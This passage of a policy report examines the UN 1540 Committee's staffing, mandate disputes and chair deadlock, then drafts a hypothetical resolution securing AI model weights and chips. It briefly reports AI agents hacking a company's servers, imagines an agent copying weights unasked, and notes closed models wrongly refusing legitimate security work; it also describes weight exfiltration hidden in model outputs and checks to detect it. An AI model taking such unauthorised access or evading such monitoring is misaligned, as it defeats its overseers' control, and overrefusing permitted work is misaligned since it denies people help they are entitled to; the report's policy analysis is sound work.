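Many of these activities depend on donors. Even the Committee's direct help, such as help with drafting a report, is limited by its own resources and voluntary contributions. On 3 March 2026 UNODA met other UN bodies and the regional coordinators to discuss how to share costs, because money was getting scarcer and competition for it was growing. Participants recommended joint workshops, back-to-back events, and in-kind contributions such as a venue or a speaker. They also thought projects would need to show measurable results to keep their donors. That will be hard for the matching procedure as long as the Committee's briefings leave out how many requests have been met.

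Tighter budgets will probably cut equipment before workshops, since workshops are cheaper and easier to share. This is the wrong order for small states such as Madagascar, which has had two planning workshops and needs people and scanners.

The coordinators' work may be at risk too. In November 2025 UNODA asked the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, a group of donor governments, to support the continued work of its coordinator for Asia and the Pacific. It also proposed an AI tool to help national authorities recognise controlled goods, which could be useful to a customs service without engineers. In February 2026 it added a training project for small island states, designed around their geography and limited institutions. By June the coordinators were still seeking support for the island project, and UNODA was inviting contributions to all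 three.

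## The Committee, its nine expert posts and the mandate to 2032

The regional coordinators work for UNODA and for regional organisations. The Committee's own specialists are the Group of Experts, who compile the matrices, follow up requests for assistance, help governments draft reports and speak at workshops. The Group has nine posts, but only six experts were working in March 2026. The Council has extended the mandate of the Committee and the Group to November 2032, though Council members still disagree about how much the experts may do without permission.

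### What the experts may do

The UN Secretary-General appoints the experts and the Committee approves them (Davenport, 2023, *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee*). The experts work mostly from documents. They have no right to enter a laboratory, question a customs officer or rule that a government has broken the resolution, and they visit a country only if its government invites the Committee. In 2024 the Committee wrote to every UN member to ask about plans to invite it, the first such letter it had sent (1540 Committee, 2025, *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee*).

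The experts' proposals also need the Committee's approval under the no-objection procedure, according to Security Council Report. If an expert wants to speak at a regional seminar, for example, the proposal goes to all fifteen members and passes if none objects.

This rule gives elected members a power they don't have in the Council, where only the five permanent members have a veto. In the Committee, any of the fifteen can keep an expert away from a seminar, and the organisers cannot appeal.

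### Six experts for 193 states

Six experts for 193 states is about 32 states each. An expert who worked 250 days a year and did nothing but follow those states could give each state less than eight days. With all nine experts at work, each would have about 21 states and could give each state nearly twelve days.

The experts have many other duties. The Committee took part in 32 outreach events in 2024 and 26 in 2025. The Group also has to update every state's matrix for the 2027 review. At the template's 2016 length, that would mean nearly 10,700 fields per expert.

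Other international bodies that monitor states have far more people:

| Body | Staff | Access to countries |
|---|---|---|
| Group of Experts | six, for nine posts | by invitation, with the Committee's clearance |
| Counter-Terrorism Committee's directorate | a few dozen | assessment visits, with the state's consent |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | several hundred | inspections of declared chemical sites |
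| IAEA | more than 2,000 | inspections of declared nuclear material |

The staff numbers are approximate and include many people who never inspect anything.

The directorate is the closest comparison to the Group of Experts. It too serves a committee of all fifteen Council members, and it monitors how states carry out Resolution 1373. It needs a government's consent to visit, but its visits are meant to assess how well the state is doing so. According to the United Nations, the directorate's head told the Council that it made such visits in 2025 to Austria, Cameroon, Chad, Hungary, Malta, Norway and Somalia. At seven visits a year, it would take more than 27 years to visit every UN member once. So a larger staff and a clearer mandate would help the Group of Experts, but would not let it check most states in person very often.

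The IAEA and the OPCW can inspect because states accepted inspection when they joined a treaty or signed a safeguards agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member demand a short-notice inspection of another, although no member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years. Safeguards inspections are not meant to judge how well a state guards its nuclear material, the physical protection duty in OP3(b). Even the IAEA, the best-staffed agency, sends advisory missions to look at that only when a government asks. There is no inspectorate for pathogens, and the experts' reading of national laws is probably the nearest substitute.

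### How much freedom the experts should have

The United States argued at consultations in 2022 that the experts should not need "individual approval for each and every action", and that no other Council body worked under such constraints. The United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the American delegate said Russia had kept experts away from events, particularly events sponsored by Western countries or dealing with sensitive subjects such as synthetic pathogens. He added that Russia had recently objected to an expert attending a forum on how states carry out the Biological Weapons Convention.

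The British delegate made the same complaint without naming Russia. The UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a statement to the Council in March 2026, repeated it, blaming "unwarranted objections" for keeping experts from events on particular regions and themes.

Russia holds that the experts must act under the Committee's strict direction. When the Council extended the mandate in February 2022, Russia warned against letting the Committee become "an invigilator, controller or judge". In August 2025 its delegate said that control and oversight were not among the Committee's functions, and that its work should not serve as a pretext for interfering in states' internal affairs. He also objected to bringing in other topics, including counter-terrorism, sanctions, digital development and information security. This objection would apply directly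 to Punzi's proposal to widen Resolution 1540 to cover AI.

Russia's argument is reasonable given the resolution's history. Several governments accepted the resolution in 2004 on the understanding that each state would choose its own laws and methods, and nobody agreed to create an inspectorate. Experts who could travel freely might gradually begin to act like one. Donors also pay for many of the workshops, so experts who could accept any invitation might go mostly to those funded by Western donors.

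This argument is much weaker for the events the American delegate described, because an expert who attends a forum on the biological treaty gains no power over any government. But the examples come from one side of the dispute, and neither side has published a count of the trips that members blocked. The Committee still took part in 58 events over two years, so the objections have restricted the experts' work without stopping it.

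Other states also share some of Russia's views, although American and British diplomats referred in 2022 to "one Council member". China, like Russia, emphasises the leading role of states. In the 2022 talks, India, China and Russia all wanted the Committee to settle the experts' role through its own internal documents. France said the role "deserves to be better defined". Russia has long asked for a clearer definition too, but of a narrower role.

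### Renewals from 2006 to 2022

The Council has given the Committee seven mandates, including the original one:

| Resolution | Adopted | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1540 | 28 April 2004 | two years |
| 1673 | 27 April 2006 | two years |
| 1810 | 25 April 2008 | three years |
| 1977 | 20 April 2011 | ten years |
| 2572 | 22 April 2021 | ten months |
| 2622 | 25 February 2022 | nine months |
| 2663 | 30 November 2022 | ten years |

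The ten-year mandate set in 2011 required the Committee to review implementation after five years and again before the mandate expired. The first review led to Resolution 2325 in December 2016, which encouraged action plans and national contact officials. The second was due before April 2021. The Committee had planned open consultations for June 2020 but postponed them because of the pandemic, so the Council briefly extended the mandate twice to let the Committee finish the review, as Security Council Report recounts.

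The second short extension came the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while Russia held the Council presidency. The vote was still unanimous. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons for 9 Months* (2022), the Russian delegate complained that nothing justified a purely technical extension and that the Council should have taken members' contributions into account. Mexico, which chaired the Committee, replied that most members had agreed to it. Nine months later the positions had reversed, and Russia proposed a plain extension.

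Mexico circulated its first draft of the long renewal on 14 November 2022, 16 days before the mandate expired. It put the fourth version under a silence procedure on 28 November, so the text would stand unless a member objected. According to Security Council Report, Russia objected to an annex setting out the experts' responsibilities and to a paragraph encouraging the Committee to consider women's participation in its work.

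The Council postponed the vote planned for 29 November by a day. Mexico replaced the annex with an instruction to the Committee to review its internal guidelines on the experts by 30 April 2023. It also softened the paragraph on women, but Russia still opposed it and submitted a rival draft that extended the mandate and changed little else. Mexico then moved the paragraph on women to the preamble, where it would not be an instruction, and Russia withdrew its draft. On 30 November, the last day of the old mandate, all fifteen members voted for Resolution 2663.

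The time pressure probably favoured Russia, because the Committee's mandate would have lapsed if the Council had not adopted a text that day, and supporters of a stronger Committee had more to lose from that than Russia did. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons for 10 Years* (2022) records several members' disappointment at what they had to drop. The British delegate particularly regretted that the text did not do more on proliferation finance. Russia, by contrast, co-sponsored the resolution and praised all members' flexibility.

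The 2022 comprehensive review was meant to inform these talks but ran into the same disputes. After considering a first draft, Committee members needed more than two months to agree on the final report, on 29 November. Russia sent an official from Moscow to take part and, according to Security Council Report, worked hard to weaken the text. Members argued over how to refer to new technologies, proliferation finance and closer work with the Council's counter-terrorism committees, and settled on fairly general recommendations.

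### Resolution 2663 in practice

Besides extending the mandate, Resolution 2663 gave the Committee several tasks. Its progress on them has been uneven:

| Task | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Submit a programme of work by the end of each January | the 2025 programme was still not agreed in August; members approved the 2026 one by mid-March |
| Brief the Council in the first quarter of each year | on time in 2024 and 2026; in August in 2025 |
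| Review guidelines on the experts by 30 April 2023 | experts' proposals still needed clearance in March 2026 |
| Hold open briefings for states and organisations | held in October 2024 and October 2025 |
| Develop voluntary reference guides | a first guide, on export controls, in 2025 |
| Develop a multi-year outreach programme | discussed in 2024 for 2025 to 2027 |
| Complete a comprehensive review by December 2027 | a paper on how to run it, adopted in December 2025 |

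The open briefings seem to have been the easiest to organise, because each speaker describes only its own experience or offers, so little has to be agreed beforehand. At the briefing on 29 and 30 October 2025, 42 states and nine organisations spoke, a decent turnout for a technical subject.

The Committee takes longer to produce guides. It spent part of 2024 discussing possible formats and topics, then agreed a concept note, and the experts began drafting a pilot. The guide on export controls came about three years after the Council had asked for such documents, and states are free to ignore it. Its publication is somewhat encouraging, because export controls are one of the Committee's most divisive subjects. China and Pakistan argue that these controls can keep peaceful technology from developing countries. In August 2025 the United States accused China of blocking the year's programme of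 work with false claims about the controls' effect on trade, and China rejected the accusation.

Under a second pilot project, which may be more useful to small states, the Committee agreed to give governments examples of legislation from different regions and legal systems. A justice ministry could copy from a country with a similar legal tradition, which should be easier than adapting a general model law. The work was still under way in August 2025.

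The 2027 review will test whether the Committee can finish a large task on time. The previous review finished about 19 months after its original deadline. The pandemic explains only part of that delay, since drafting and negotiation took most of the second half of 2022. This time the experts started early on the matrices, but there were only six experts in March 2026. South Korea has also asked the Committee to consider whether the matrix template still reflects developments in science and technology. Another change to the template would again make results harder to compare with earlier ones, but keeping it could leave out newer risks.

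Several states want the review to consider those risks. Algeria told the Council in August 2025 that AI had intensified the threat of terrorists acquiring such weapons. Any recommendation on AI would need Russia's agreement, and in 2022 even the wording on new technologies was contentious.

### A year without a chair

The 1540 Committee had no chair when 2026 began, and neither did the Council's other committees and working groups. By 17 September, Council members had still not agreed on who should lead them, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

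Elected members normally hold these positions, but all five permanent members must approve the list. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that members treat the list as a package, so a dispute over one committee holds up all of them. In the first dispute, the United States opposed Colombia's bid to chair the committee on sanctions against Haiti, apparently because of tensions between the two countries' presidents. Colombia gave up its bid in December 2025.

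The dispute that followed is about sanctions on Iran, not Resolution 1540. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany moved to restore the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had suspended. Russia and China say those sanctions ended for good that October, so they refuse to approve a package that includes a chair for the Iran committee, while the Western members insist on including one. Colombia proposed appointing the Iran chair separately, at a meeting of that committee. The Western members accepted, but Russia and China apparently did not want the committee to meet at all.

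On 19 August 2026 the ten elected members and the five due to join in 2027 publicly complained that this was the longest delay in the Council's history. In their statement, published by the Latvian Foreign Ministry as *Joint press stakeout on subsidiary bodies by the elected members*, they blamed the deadlock on a lack of flexibility and said there were enough workable proposals. In *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026), Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, said Russia was retaliating for the return of the Iran sanctions, with China's implicit support. The Russian ambassador accused Western members of refusing to reconsider outdated sanctions.

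In the meantime the Council's president, a role that rotates monthly, does the chairs' most urgent work. The United Kingdom submitted the 1540 Committee's programme of work as president in February, and the United States gave the Committee's annual briefing in March. The Committee agreed its 2026 programme without a chair, and sooner than in 2025, when it still had none in August. Panama's ambassador, Eloy Alfaro de Alba, had become chair on 29 May that year, so a chair evidently can't overcome a member's objection.

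The absence of a chair probably matters more for slower work. In 2024 the chair wrote to Madagascar about its request for help and met governments that had never sent a report. A president with one month in office and many other duties is unlikely to do either. Some members also think the other committees should not run normally during the deadlock, because normal operation would reduce the pressure to end it.

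Even a quick agreement would leave little continuity for the 2027 review. Panama leaves the Council at the end of 2026, along with Denmark, Greece, Pakistan and Somalia, according to UA.News' *The UN Security Council Has Not Agreed on a Successor to Guterres* (2026). The next chair will have to learn the job during the review year.

### Why the Committee outlasted the North Korea panel

The Council also had a panel of experts to monitor its sanctions on North Korea. Unlike the Group of Experts, the panel investigated violations and reported who had committed them. The Council renewed it a year at a time, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, which ended 14 years of monitoring.

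The sanctions on North Korea and the committee that oversees them continued after the panel ended, and Council presidents briefed members on the committee's work in February and May 2026. But the Council no longer had independent investigators to tell it who was breaking the sanctions.

Most expert panels that monitor sanctions depend on short renewals of this kind. The United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2825 (2026), Security Council Extends Sanctions Regime* (2026) reports that the group monitoring sanctions on the Democratic Republic of the Congo received a mandate only until August 2027. The Group of Experts on Resolution 1540 does not face such a vote until 2032. Closing it earlier would require a new resolution, which the United States, the United Kingdom or France could veto. The veto power that ended the North Korea panel would therefore protect the 1540 experts until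 their mandate expires.

The Committee's long mandate is probably only one reason it has survived. Its experts record laws and accuse nobody, so no permanent member has much reason to want them gone. Russia, by contrast, had a strong motive to get rid of the North Korea panel. The British ambassador accuses Russia of using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, and the panel's investigators could have reported on such deals. If the 1540 experts gained the power to investigate, a permanent member might want to get rid of them too.

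A permanent member can also weaken a group of experts without a veto. In April 2026 Russia and China rejected all eight candidates that the UN Secretariat had proposed for the panel on Iran, diplomats told The National. Five months later both countries vetoed an American draft to extend that panel's mandate that eleven members supported. The 1540 Committee must approve its experts, so a member could keep posts empty at any time before 2032. Nobody has shown that such blocking explains the three vacancies of March 2026, which the Committee was still considering.

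The mandate runs until 30 November 2032, and the Council will hold another comprehensive review before deciding whether to renew it. Any permanent member could veto the renewal, or bargain until the last day as Russia did in 2022. The duties in OP1 to OP3 have no expiry date, so states would still have to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists if the Committee closed.

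## A resolution on AI model weights and chips, drafted on the 1540 model

An AI security mandate would copy the duties in operative paragraphs 1 to 3 of Resolution 1540. Its supporters could ask governments to interpret that resolution as covering AI, or ask the Security Council for a second resolution.

### Reading AI into the existing resolution

Interpreting Resolution 1540 to cover AI would not require a vote. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that states already have a binding mandate to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups. They want governments to affirm, inside and outside the 1540 Committee, that this mandate extends to AI that could help such groups. This looks unlikely in the Committee because Russia has objected to bringing in digital topics, but any government could affirm it in its own national report.

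Beatrice Nicolini doubts that the wording allows it. In *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, she argues that AI is not a "means of delivery", because it only improves the systems that disperse an agent, and that states have always understood "related materials" as things like precursors, toxins and specialised equipment. Punzi disagrees on one narrow case and thinks that an autonomous system designed to deliver such a weapon would count as a means of delivery. Punzi is probably right, since the definition mentions "unmanned systems". Nicolini's point about related materials is too strong, because the definition includes "technology" on national control lists.

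AI can already come under these lists. Hyuk Kim (2024), a non-proliferation researcher, notes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls, defines controlled technology as information required to develop, produce or use a listed item. An engineer who writes software to find faults in equipment that makes controlled materials may therefore need a licence to send it abroad, though the same techniques have ordinary civilian uses. This definition covers AI only when it is used for a listed item, so it does not cover a general chatbot.

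Kim worries that AI makes licensing harder, though he does not ask for an amendment. Officials usually weigh the item, its destination, its stated use and its user. For AI, the item is hard to define, the destination matters less when software travels by email or runs in the cloud, and a buyer can retrain a civilian model for military work. That leaves officials to judge the user. Governments agree about the best-known terrorist groups but not about most other users, and a refused buyer's government may conclude that the exporter sees it as a rival. Kim fears that this could gradually turn a resolution about non-state actors into one about states.

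Nicolini proposes either amending Resolution 1540 or adopting a new resolution on emerging technologies. An amendment would build on duties that states already know, but she expects technologically advanced states to resist it and worries that it would stretch the original mandate. She thinks a new resolution would fit the subject better but might take years to negotiate. Her main concern is AI-enabled weapons, such as the Kargu-2 drone that may have attacked people in Libya in 2020 without human control. Punzi's concerns extend to propaganda. Only Nicolini's new resolution comes close to an AI security mandate, since it would require states to control access to cloud-based training, but it would not require them to protect model weights from theft.

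Officials who work on Resolution 1540 discuss AI anyway. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) describes a March 2026 forum in Manila where Japanese and Philippine officials and companies discussed semiconductors, AI and biotechnology, and a June symposium that covered rented services and intangible transfers. These meetings can spread good practice, but they do not create a duty to secure an AI model.

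### A hypothetical text

The clauses in this table are hypothetical. They follow the order of Resolution 1540 but replace weapons and related materials with "covered weights" (the weights of the most capable models) and "covered chips" (the most powerful AI chips).

| Paragraph | Duty in Resolution 1540 | Hypothetical AI version | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OP1 | give no support to non-state actors that seek the weapons | States shall give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain covered weights or chips without authorisation | only with "without authorisation", because the lawful holders are private companies |
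| OP2 | pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring, possessing or transferring them | States shall prohibit anyone from acquiring, copying, transferring or using covered weights without authorisation, and from assisting or financing this | for theft, yes; for publication, disputed |
| OP3(a) | account for and secure related materials | States shall register covered chips and the holders of covered weights, and require holders to log every copy | well for chips, poorly for weights |
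| OP3(b) | protect them physically | States shall require holders to keep security able to defeat criminal groups and insiders | feasible, though leading companies may still fall short |
| OP3(c) | stop trafficking at borders | States shall detect and stop illicit trade in covered chips | for large shipments |
| OP3(d) | control exports, transit and end users | States shall license exports and re-exports of covered chips, and large-scale remote access to them | depends on transit hubs and cloud companies |
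| OP6 | call for national control lists | States shall apply a common annex that defines covered weights and chips | no treaty list exists to copy |

The AI version of OP6 is stricter than the original, which only calls on states to develop control lists. OP5, which protects the three weapons treaties and the two inspection agencies, has no AI version because there are no equivalent AI treaties or agencies yet.

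### When the lawful holders are private companies

A company that runs a nuclear plant has a state licence, so it acts under lawful authority and does not count as a non-state actor under Resolution 1540. But in most countries nobody needs a licence to train an AI model or keep its weights. If drafters replaced "weapons" with "weights", OP2 would oblige the United States to prohibit OpenAI and Anthropic from possessing their own models, and OP1 would arguably forbid the US government to buy their services.

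The words "without authorisation" avoid this, but the drafters would have to decide who authorises. If the state does, developers would need licences, much as nuclear operators do. Licensing would also cover a company that sold its weights to a terrorist front. But it would require a regulator in every country with a developer, and the current American government prefers voluntary commitments.

If the owner's consent were enough to authorise access to model weights, many countries could act quickly by using their existing laws on computer crime and trade secrets. But owners could still sell or give weights to anyone. The Stimson Center notes that concern about private manufacturers, shippers and brokers helped bring about Resolution 1540, and trusting every owner would ignore that concern. A reasonable compromise would be to accept the owner's consent for access inside a company and require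 a state licence for any transfer to another company or country.

Prohibiting the theft of weights would leave other ways to get a model's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a better one's answers, without access to its weights. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also bought logs of other people's conversations with American models. China rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain Chinese developers. Adding distillation to OP2 would bring this trade dispute into a text about terrorists, so a sponsor who wanted China's vote would leave it out.

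Research ideas would be even harder to include. RAND, an American research organisation, points out that the algorithmic insights behind a model exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in conversation. RAND thinks companies can still take practical steps to protect them. But a criminal law against acquiring them could apply to any engineer who changes employer.

The definition of a non-state actor also does not account for AI systems that act on their own. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If an agent copied covered weights that nobody had told it to take, there might be no person with criminal intent to prosecute. The draft could make companies responsible for what their systems take, which is closer to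 product safety law than to anything in OP2.

### What counts as a covered model

AI has no treaty list of the kind Resolution 1540 relies on, and Nicolini notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral forum for export controls on dual-use goods, does not regulate AI algorithms. Kim describes one national attempt, a 2020 US interim rule on software that analyses satellite and aerial images. One of the rule's criteria was the use of a deep convolutional neural network. Businesses including ride-hailing companies objected because this technique is standard for classifying images and so did little to distinguish sensitive software.

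Chips are easier to define, because engineers can measure their speed and how fast they exchange data. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips on this basis since October 2022. For weights, the simplest measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the government announced that May that it was withdrawing the rule.

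A compute threshold is easy to check but soon becomes outdated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and about 1.2 × 10^24 in four. Within a year, a fixed threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover that capability.

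The Council would have to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to keep terrorists from a particular danger, such as expert help with a pathogen, has to fall every year and will cover more and more developers, including small ones. One meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as companies spend more, and will stop covering models that pose the older danger. The mandate's purpose would require lowering the threshold, but political pressure would probably raise it, because lowering it would be unpopular with almost everyone and raising it would suit the companies and their governments.

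Drafters could instead define covered weights by what the model can do. An evaluator might test whether a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, which would track the danger directly. But a model can be tested only after it is built, so its weights need protection before anyone knows whether the definition covers them. Kim's point about retraining applies too, because a model that passes the test today may fail it after a user trains it further. Few governments have the staff to run such tests, so most would rely on the developer or a foreign institute.

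The two measures work better together, using compute to select models for testing and the results to determine which ones to guard. The annex would still need updating, and if a committee of all fifteen Council members did this under the no-objection procedure, one member could keep an outdated number in place for years. If each state set its own threshold, as Resolution 1540 in effect allows with control lists, a state could set it just high enough to exempt its own companies' models.

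### Guarding something a thief can copy

A nuclear operator detects theft by weighing and counting its material. An inventory of model weights would not reveal theft by copying, because the original stays in place. Accounting for weights under OP3(a) therefore has to track copies, the people and programs with access to them, and the data that leaves the building.

RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights. It recommended that developers keep all copies on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, hire outsiders to test their defences and run programmes against insider threats. None of these measures was in wide use at the time, though RAND thought developers could adopt all of them within a year. The study also set out five security levels, which have become the usual scale for weight security. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025)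 summarises them.

| Level | Attackers the system can likely stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals who make opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks |
| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the very best of them (plausibly) |

A mandate against non-state actors corresponds most closely to SL3, because terrorists are unlikely to be better hackers than organised criminals and their best chance might be a sympathetic employee. SL4 and SL5 are mainly about foreign governments, which OP2 does not cover, so the duty is much easier to meet. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 security controls for SL3 and estimates that an organisation could put them in place in six to 12 months. Work on SL5 is less advanced, and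 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is only a first revision.

Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 Security Standard with similar attackers in mind. The standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), aimed to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. It covered terrorist organisations, criminal groups, corporate spies and employees, as well as state programmes that attack widely with known techniques, but not states that invent new attacks for one target. The paper criticises Anthropic for giving no quantitative threshold for its security measures, so an outsider could not easily check whether it had met its own standard. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy that contained the standard.

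Developers do not say publicly which RAND level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

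Gupta writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that the companies' protections can deter criminals and other non-state attackers. That is hard to reconcile with a rating below SL3, the level meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). It added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. So some of the companies best able to pay for security might not yet comply with a duty aimed at stopping terrorists.

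This is a good argument for making the duty binding. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". But Rosen said that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening supply chains and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow development.

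RAND wrote that its 2024 benchmarks are guidelines and should not be treated as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. China and Russia would also be reluctant to write its SL3 controls into a resolution, because they are adapted from an American government catalogue. A draft could instead state the required result, as the table does with "security able to defeat criminal groups and insiders", and let each state choose the method. That wording would have the same weakness as "appropriate effective" in Resolution 1540, because each government would judge its own companies.

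Some accounting for weights may still be possible, because they have to leave through a network. A developer can limit how much data its servers send out. If the weights take up one terabyte and the servers can send out only ten gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to move them. Attackers might hide the weights in a model's ordinary answers to avoid detection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking that the answers are what the model would produce, aiming to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. A government could ask for evidence of such checks, but its inspectors would need considerable skill to judge it.

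### Chips, transit hubs and rented computing

Chips suit the 1540 model much better. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with far broader aims, includes detailed rules for a register of the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of chips in large clusters. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. A customs service could run a similar register, since regulators already track radioactive sources in much the same way.

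Smuggling would strain such a system, as it already strains American export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little is known about the trade.

In one smuggling case, the US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Workers in American warehouses had replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fictitious company. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, one of the chips in the scheme, to approved customers in China. Customs officers in other countries will find it hard to follow one government's control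 list if that government can change a chip's status overnight.

Transit hubs matter as much for AI chips as they did for the Khan network. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with lying to server suppliers about the final users of equipment that was sent on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. That July Malaysia began requiring permits for the export, transit and trans-shipment of American AI chips. It already had a strategic trade law, which several other ASEAN members lack. A mandate could help by giving hubs a reason to act that did not come from Washington.

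China, however, is the destination in nearly all these cases, and the buyers are mostly businesses that Beijing does not regard as criminals. China would not vote for a resolution that enforced American export controls against it. The version of OP3(d) most likely to pass would require states to license and check exports without specifying which countries may buy.

Such a clause would have little effect on terrorists, because running a stolen model takes much less hardware than training one. A server with eight H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough to hold one of DeepSeek's best-known models, which has 671 billion weights, at one byte per weight. A customs service that looks for shipments of thousands of chips could easily miss one server. Chip controls can make it much harder for a group to train its own advanced model, but they offer little protection once weights have leaked.

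A group may not need to import anything. Kim points out that cloud companies rent out the latest chips and the tools for building AI, so a customer can use hardware in another country. The hypothetical OP3(d) therefore covers remote access. Cloud companies would have to identify large customers and ask what they were doing, as banks do. They could probably spot a huge training run, but a customer running one copy of a stolen model would look like thousands of others.

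Better chips could do some of the checking. Hendrycks and colleagues want firmware, the software built into a chip, to confirm periodically to a trusted authority that nobody has tampered with the chip. A chip could also lock itself if it detected tampering, or require permission before joining a larger network. Governments would worry about who controls the lock. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests requiring several countries to approve any restriction, with public logs, outside audits and an expiry date, so that no government could use the chips for censorship. These are sensible safeguards, though agreeing on them would take much longer than agreeing on Resolution 1540 did.

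### How few countries hold weights and chips

Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Its data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total, so the shares are rough. In the same year, University of Oxford researchers counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 per cent of the centres that other organisations used for AI work.

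By the Oxford count, about 160 UN members had nothing to secure under OP3(a) and (b). They could say so in a one-line declaration, which would spare small ministries much of the work that Resolution 1540 gave them. Some would still matter as transit hubs or as places to register front companies.

American companies develop most of the leading closed models, but serving customers abroad can mean keeping copies of the weights in foreign data centres. Each host country would then have weights to guard. RAND's advice to keep all copies on a few systems would reduce the number of hosts, but companies would have to accept slower service or less business abroad.

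Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which is not a member of the UN. Taiwan could not vote on the resolution or report to a committee as other governments do, and China would object to any wording that treated it as a state. Resolution 1540 has the same gap, but Taiwan matters far more to the supply of AI chips than it ever did to that of nuclear or chemical goods.

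### Open-weight models

All of these duties depend on developers trying to keep the weights secret, but many developers publish them. Governments would probably disagree about how to treat publication more than about any other clause. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If the gap is the same for dangerous capabilities, which is uncertain, guarding a closed model would keep those capabilities from terrorists for only about four months.

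The drafters would have to address the publication of model weights. OP2 forbids transfers to non-state actors, and publishing a file on the internet makes it available to all of them. If the resolution did not mention publication, some governments would argue that it banned open-weight models and others that it did not affect them.

An explicit exemption for published weights would be the easiest to negotiate, and the withdrawn American rule of January 2025 included one. But then a company that kept its model secret would have to pay for SL3 security, while one that published an equally dangerous model would have no duty at all. Some developers might publish partly to avoid the cost.

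A ban on publishing covered weights would remove that problem, but the permanent members would be very unlikely to accept it. Chinese companies have embraced open weights, and CBS News reports that researchers think this is narrowing China's gap with the United States. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says its open-weight Kimi K3 beats some leading closed models at certain tasks. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also encouraged open models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit them. Many developing countries would probably oppose a ban too, because open-weight models tend to be cheaper and users can adapt them.

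The case for open weights is partly about security. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, leading closed models refused to help with some of the work because their safeguards wrongly flagged it as hacking. Its staff used open-weight models instead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that closing access alone would push the risk into places that governments can see less well. It compares weights to encryption, which spread despite attempts to control it, and proposes that governments control hardware instead. That argument is stronger for models already in circulation than for unreleased ones.

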